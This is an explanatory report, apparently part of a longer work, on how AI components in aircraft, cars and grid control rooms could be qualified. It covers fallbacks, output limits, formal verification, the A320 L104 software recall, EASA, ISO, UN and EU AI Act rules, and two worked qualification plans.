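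An AI component in a similar position needs a backup that can complete the task without it, such as a conventional autopilot that can land using radio signals. If the only possible backup is another learned component, the problem of shared errors described above applies to it too. A human backup is less reliable than it looks on a system diagram. A driver might need five seconds to look up and take over, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. The operator of the Uber car was looking at a phone shortly before the crash.

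Where no backup exists, the designer can still limit what the component may do, which is the closest thing to derating. An airline might let its chatbot grant refunds of up to $50, up to 100 times a day. Even if every refund were a mistake, the airline would lose at most $5,000 a day in refunds. For an action that nobody can undo or cap, such as steering an aircraft just above the runway, the designer can only demand much stronger evidence before use or leave the learned component out.

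### What engineers can prove about the surrounding code

The code that checks inputs, enforces such limits and hands over control is ordinary software. Programmers write its rules, so engineers can state what it should do and prove that it does, which they cannot do for the model inside it.

Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Working from compiled code matters because a compiler can introduce errors that are not in the source code.

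The proofs started from existing tests that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and wait for a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover every input below 64 megabytes for 239 of these test programs. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. This guarantee is valuable for code that receives images or messages from strangers, and random testing could not have provided it.

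A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing, so someone has to write further properties for each product's safety wrapper. One might be that the wrapper never passes on an elevator command of more than 5 degrees. If the wrapper replaces every larger command with 5, a proof can show that the limit holds whatever the network produces, but not that a command of 4 degrees was right. An airline could restrict its chatbot to displaying paragraphs from the approved refund policy and prove that nothing else reaches the customer, but the chatbot might still choose the wrong paragraph.

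These proofs also assume that the processor behaves as modeled. A flipped bit can break that assumption, so verified code still needs protected memory and redundant channels.

### The A320 and software version L104

The dive of a JetBlue A320 in October 2025 shows how an update can weaken protections that worked before. The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. Airbus had found version L104 of the ELAC susceptible to upsets. Airlines had to return each aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before its next flight, though they could fly it up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop. By 1 December, according to SIDC, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 affected aircraft were still waiting for the change.

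The European authority renewed its order in July 2026. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still requires operators to replace L104, but now accepts later approved versions as well as L103+. It warns that an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear.

The authorities have been more cautious about the cause than Airbus, which pointed to solar radiation. Visual Approach, an aviation analyst's newsletter, checked American satellite data and found that the Sun had been unusually quiet that week. It also noted that a strong solar storm on 12 November had caused no known dives. SIDC agrees that no solar proton event was under way and considers a cosmic ray more likely. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so the lack of a storm is evidence against a solar cause but not against a flipped bit.

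EASA does not mention radiation, and its directive describes an ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's account, as reproduced by the independent search site NTSB Reports, lists a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible factor. Investigators also sent other components to their makers for testing, and a German manufacturer of inertial sensors has joined as a technical adviser. They therefore do not seem to have concluded that the ELAC alone was the cause.

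It is also unconfirmed why L104 was more vulnerable. Daniels suspects that it introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and whose critical data the software did not store in triplicate. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that the function depended on software outside its responsibility, according to a message quoted in Daniels (2025), *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*. If this guess is right, the new function did not benefit from the aircraft's redundant computers.

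Citing early information from the United States, BEA adds that the dive probably occurred while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. A handover can therefore be dangerous in itself, so testers should trigger the switch to a fallback at awkward moments as well as in steady conditions.

The repair was quick because airlines could reinstall an earlier certified version. The operator of an AI component has the same option only if it keeps the previous model, prompt and tools in working order. If it rents the model, the vendor must also commit to keeping the old version available for a time after releasing the new one.

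## Writing a qualification plan for an AI component under current rules

A radiation test plan can specify Method 1019, a dose and a pass limit, and a reviewer can check the test report against all three. AI components have no equivalent method. In late 2026, several of the rules that will govern them are drafts or do not apply yet, and most focus more on how developers build and check a component than on the stress it must withstand.

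### Aviation

EASA plans to ask for more evidence where people rely more on the AI. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities. Level 0 systems analyse data with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention in real time. A runway detector that shows the crew an estimated position would probably be Level 1. If it steered the aircraft while the crew supervised, it would be Level 2.

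The agency published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They set general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Rules for generative AI, which includes language models, will come later.

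A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect these general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from airworthiness and pilot licensing to ground handling. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, and that the agency had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal.

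Until the rules are final, an applicant works from EASA's concept paper on AI. Issue 02, from March 2024, includes a worked example of a visual landing system similar to the runway detector. EASA can make parts of the paper relevant to a project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to handle a novel feature. But EASA describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval. Proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026, adds Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts). EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.

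The central idea in these papers is learning assurance, meaning planned steps that give confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and the training. In outline, the developer has to:

1. write requirements for the component, including its ODD;
2. collect and label data, show that the data cover the ODD, and keep the test data apart from the training data;
3. record the choice of model, training method and measures of performance;
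4. train the model and check it against the requirements, including its stability when inputs change slightly;
5. convert the model for the aircraft's computer and check it again there;
6. verify independently that the data and the learning process were sound.

The fifth step applies the same principle as irradiating chips after burn-in, because conversion can change the answers. The first step is less settled. Werner and colleagues developed their method for writing an ODD because developers had no further guidance on the concept.

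EASA therefore wants evidence about both the product and the process. The nearest equivalent in electronics is the Qualified Manufacturers List, which also covers both. But a good process record is weaker evidence for a detector than for a transistor. A chipmaker knows which features of an oxide affect its radiation response and can hold them within limits, whereas nobody can yet say how much the rate of rare failures would fall if training images were labelled better.

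In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, the agency also suggests questions for early meetings with applicants, including whether the validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and what the system should not be used for. The second question would also be useful to buyers of "rad-hard" parts.

Industry is writing its own process standard, SAE ARP6983, which the European body EUROCAE will publish as ED-324. It covers safety-related aircraft products that contain machine learning, and its drafts concentrate on models that stop learning before they enter service. In 2024 EASA said it would draw partly on this work, then unfinished, to complete its guidance on acceptable methods. Before building a plan around the standard, a planner should ask SAE or EUROCAE which text is current and ask the authority whether it accepts that text. Even when finished, ARP6983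 would be a development standard and would not provide a rating equivalent to the krad rating used for electronics.

### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, comes closer to addressing unlisted inputs. It classifies driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The developer tests the known hazardous scenarios directly, then drives and simulates widely to argue that few unknown hazardous ones remain. Low dose rates were such an unknown hazard for bipolar chips until 1991. The standard calls for evidence about both product and process, but the developer sets and justifies the acceptable level of risk, so two cars that follow ISO 21448 may have met quite different targets.

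ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in cars, including how to handle training data and structure the safety argument. It also covers both kinds of evidence, with the emphasis on the process. It is a "publicly available specification", an ISO document with a limited life. ISO normally reviews these after three years, so it would decide around the end of 2027 whether to extend this one, turn it into a full standard or withdraw it.

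The most direct counterpart to a radiation rating is in UN Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering. The first version, in force since 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When another car cuts in ahead, the system has to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

*t* = *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35

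where *t* is in seconds and *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the stopping-distance formula from the car monitor divided by speed, with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, *t* is about 1.2 seconds, so the system has to cope with a car that cuts in about 12 metres ahead, provided that the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand.

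A tester can set up that manoeuvre on a track and see whether the car passes. Like a dose rating, the regulation specifies both the stress and the required result. But the formula defines the stress only by the other car's movement, and leaves out its colour, the glare behind it and anything else that might stop a learned detector from detecting it. The regulation therefore also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from cars in service.

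A broader UN regulation, covering automated driving in general, was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft relies more on a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence), audits and monitoring in service. It covers many more situations than a lane-keeping rule, so it cannot reduce them to one formula. Anyone planning a test should work from the adopted text and check when it takes effect in the country concerned.

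### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The supplier has to state the accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use, which is the closest European law comes to a data sheet for AI. But the article sets no thresholds or test conditions, so a supplier could state an accuracy of 99% without saying how it changes under stress, much like giving a krad rating without a dose rate. Other articles cover the process, including risk management, data and quality management.

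These requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. One reason was that the technical standards were late. A supplier who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had so far published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. That standard covers quality management within the supplier's organisation, and the tests of accuracy and robustness are still in development.

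Article 15 affects aircraft only indirectly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven articles of the aviation law that now require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. Aviation will meet that duty through EASA's proposals, so anyone planning the qualification of a runway detector should follow the proposals and treat Article 15 as background.

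A language model that advises the operators of an electricity grid may fall directly under the Act, because Annex III includes safety components of the electricity supply. The amended definition of a safety component covers any component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exemption for AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as user assistance or efficiency. A model that drafts shift reports would probably be exempt, but one that recommends which line to disconnect after an alarm probably would not.

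If a supplier lawfully puts the first unit of a type and model on the market before the deadline, later units of the same design are exempt from the new requirements until the design changes significantly. A design under this rule is somewhat like a lot in radiation engineering. A supplier who swaps in a new language model may lose the exemption.

It also matters who checks the evidence. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently come within the scheme for outside assessment bodies. The supplier of a control-room adviser assesses its own product, which is qualification but not certification.

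### Sandia's maturity levels

Sandia National Laboratories needs AI it can trust for nuclear weapons and other national security work. In *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, Acquesta (2024) describes a five-year goal of moving towards a certification process. She explains that Sandia's problem differs from a typical company's because its data are often sparse, its models have to extrapolate beyond those data, and an adversary may be trying to make the models fail.

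The starting point is a method Sandia published in 2007 for judging computer simulations. Reviewers rate several kinds of evidence on a scale from 0 to 3. For uncertainty, level 0 means judgement alone. At level 1, engineers calculate how uncertainties affect the result but do not separate natural variation from lack of knowledge. At level 2, they separate the two, with some outside review. Level 3 adds a comprehensive analysis with no significant untested assumptions, and independent review. Under this method, level 2 is suitable for supporting a qualification, and level 3 for a certification decision that rests on the simulation itself.

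Acquesta finds that validation and uncertainty analysis transfer readily to AI. Verification is harder, because for a simulation it means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and a learned model does not start from equations. Sandia's scheme replaces the fidelity of a simulated shape with the quality of the training data, and adds explainability.

Her example is an epidemic model whose equations are known to be incomplete, so a neural network learns a correction from the data. The correction can reduce the error in the equations, but it adds uncertainty from the network's design, its fitted numbers and their rounding. Training can also settle on a poor solution, even though a large enough network can in theory approximate almost any function.

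The scheme grades evidence about both the product and the process. A maturity level therefore measures how thoroughly people checked a prediction, unlike a rating of 300 krad, which measures how much radiation a part survived. A model could have level 3 evidence that it works only in a narrow range. The two ratings would be most useful together, since a krad figure alone does not show whether the test included the worst-case voltage.

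### Two plans

The plans below apply these requirements and the methods from the earlier tasks to two invented systems. The runway detector shows the crew an estimated position and does not steer. The control-room adviser is a language model that recommends steps from approved procedures when something goes wrong on an electricity grid. It cannot operate switches. The marks are judgements that no authority has endorsed.

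| Task | Runway detector | Control-room adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The 2026 ODD's range of approaches, in clear daylight, at 40 named runways. Partly achievable: geometry has units, image content does not | One grid, its alarms and procedures, and questions in English. Partly achievable: engineers can list alarms but not questions |
| Factors | Blur, noise, contrast, sun angle, wet surface, camera tilt. Partly achievable: measurable, but the list may be incomplete | Alarm combinations, faulty readings, wording, length of conversation. Not achievable today: no natural end to the list, and few scales |
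| Worst-case search | Covering arrays, a simulator search, then flights near the worst points. Partly achievable: finds failures but cannot rule out more | Past incidents and model-written conversations, graded by operators. Partly achievable: same limit, and graders miss errors |
| Sample size and claim | 3,000 approaches without a failure, to show at most 1 failure in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Achievable: for this use and this rate | 3,000 simulated disturbances without harmful advice, for the same figure. Partly achievable: nobody knows the real mix |
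| Change control | Checksum, frozen configuration, retest after changes. Achievable: the developer controls every part | Fixed model, prompt and procedures, with daily replay. Partly achievable: a vendor may change a rented model |
| Fallback | Comparison with radio guidance, and a crew able to land without the detector. Achievable: these aids already exist | Written procedures, and no link to the switches. Partly achievable: people may follow bad advice |

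The most useful line of the plan is the one that limits the detector to 40 named runways. Suppose the developer records 75 approaches at each and finds no failure. This gives the 3,000 approaches in the table, and they cover every runway where the detector will be used. If the developer instead wanted approval for all of the roughly 980 runways in the 2026 dataset, the 40 would be only a sample. If they were chosen at random and showed no failures, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the detector has trouble at no more than about 7% of the runways, or about 70 of them.

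Recording the approaches is practical. Twenty airliners with cameras, each making four suitable approaches a day, would collect 3,000 in about 38 days, while the crews landed as usual and satellite positioning provided the correct answers. The developer should spread the work over a year to include low winter sun and summer haze. The claimed failure rate would be an average across runways, and a runway at which the detector failed on 4% of approaches would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no failure in 75. One failure in 1,000 approaches is acceptable only because the crew has other guidance. If the detector were the only guide in the last seconds before landing, the same plan would fall short by several orders of magnitude.

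The same arithmetic applies to the adviser, but good samples are harder to get. If the grid has 20 serious disturbances a year, it would take 150 years to observe 3,000. Engineers therefore have to invent them, and the result covers only the disturbances they thought of. Experienced operators would also need 1,000 hours to judge the advice in 3,000 cases, at 20 minutes each.

A plan for the adviser also needs to test the people who use it. Suppliers of similar tools tend to rely on their users. One finalist in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September was a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options. According to Ryan, its maker told customers that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That makes the pilot responsible, but it doesn't show how often a pilot will notice a mistake. EASA warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

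The supplier could measure this by inserting 300 wrong recommendations into simulator drills. If operators acted on 60 of them, they would be acting on one in five errors, and a rate of one bad recommendation in 1,000 would become one bad action in 5,000. This estimate is probably optimistic, because operators expect trouble in a drill. In daily work, they have little reason to keep checking a system that is right 999 times in 1,000.

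EASA (2025) listed a joint study with Lufthansa of a similar product, a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model. But the agency's first proposal does not cover generative AI, so even a supplier of such an assistant to an airline could not yet write a qualification plan against a specific European rule.

### Is confined use enough?

Given the marks in the table, an authority has a choice. Some would accept a component that has passed stress tests across a defined range of operating conditions, provided nobody uses it outside that range. Others would refuse any component for which nobody can state the range.

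Among published positions, those of the aviation authorities come closest to the first view. EASA wants evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", and according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI recommends a similar step-by-step approach. Both agencies also want evidence about development, so neither holds that stress tests alone are enough.

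The case for this view is that all qualification is conditional. Europa Clipper's parts were rated for a certain radiation dose, and the mission planners chose a trajectory that kept them within it. Nobody objected that the parts would fail at ten times that dose. By the same reasoning, a detector used only at 40 runways in clear daylight can be qualified for those conditions even if it would fail in others.

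But components also fail inside their envelopes. Bipolar chips did so because their envelope left out the dose rate, and an AI component's envelope leaves out many more such conditions. Supporters of confined use reasonably answer that the envelope is only one of several protections. An authority can start with uses where a failure does little harm, require a fallback, and widen the envelope as the service record grows. EASA says some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, so refusing to approve them also leaves people exposed to risks that the AI would have reduced.

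No authority seems to have adopted the second view in those words. It differs from the objection that learned components are opaque. The small collision-avoidance networks, for example, are hard to interpret, but their envelope consists of a few numerical ranges. The closest published argument is probably Littlewood and Strigini's from 1993, on the limits of testing for ultra-high reliability, but it concerns how small a failure rate a test can show and applies even where the envelope is clear.

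The argument for refusal is that if nobody can say which inputs are inside the envelope, nobody can confine the component to it, and a test result does not describe any definite population. One objection is that authorities license pilots and doctors, whose envelopes nobody can state either. Defenders of refusal can reply that people have a long record in these jobs and mostly make their mistakes one at a time, while an unknown weakness in one model could affect every control room that uses it on the same day.

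Much of the disagreement is about what counts as stating an envelope. "English questions about alarms, up to 200 words" mostly describes the form of the input, though it might be accepted as a statement. A stricter test would be whether two engineers, given an input and no access to the component, would agree on whether it was inside the envelope and on what a correct output would be. A runway detector largely passes, because they can check the aircraft's position and the weather and draw the box around the runway themselves. The adviser passes for a single known alarm with one approved procedure, but fails for a free-form question during an unfamiliar combination of faults, when operators would most want help.

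By that test, confined use is a reasonable basis for accepting the detector as an aid to the crew. An authority should refuse to let anyone depend on the adviser's free-text answers in an emergency, but it need not ban the adviser. EASA suggests that tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The same principle would let an operator use the adviser to find a procedure, as long as the operator checked it against the state of the grid before acting and the safety case did not rely on the model. The adviser would save time only if a thorough check were faster than finding the procedure by hand.

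In the EU, the second view also has a practical gap for the adviser. The supplier does its own assessment, so no authority can refuse the product before it goes on sale. The decision falls to the grid operator, who can ask for the test report, the logs and a written envelope, and decline to buy if the supplier cannot provide them.
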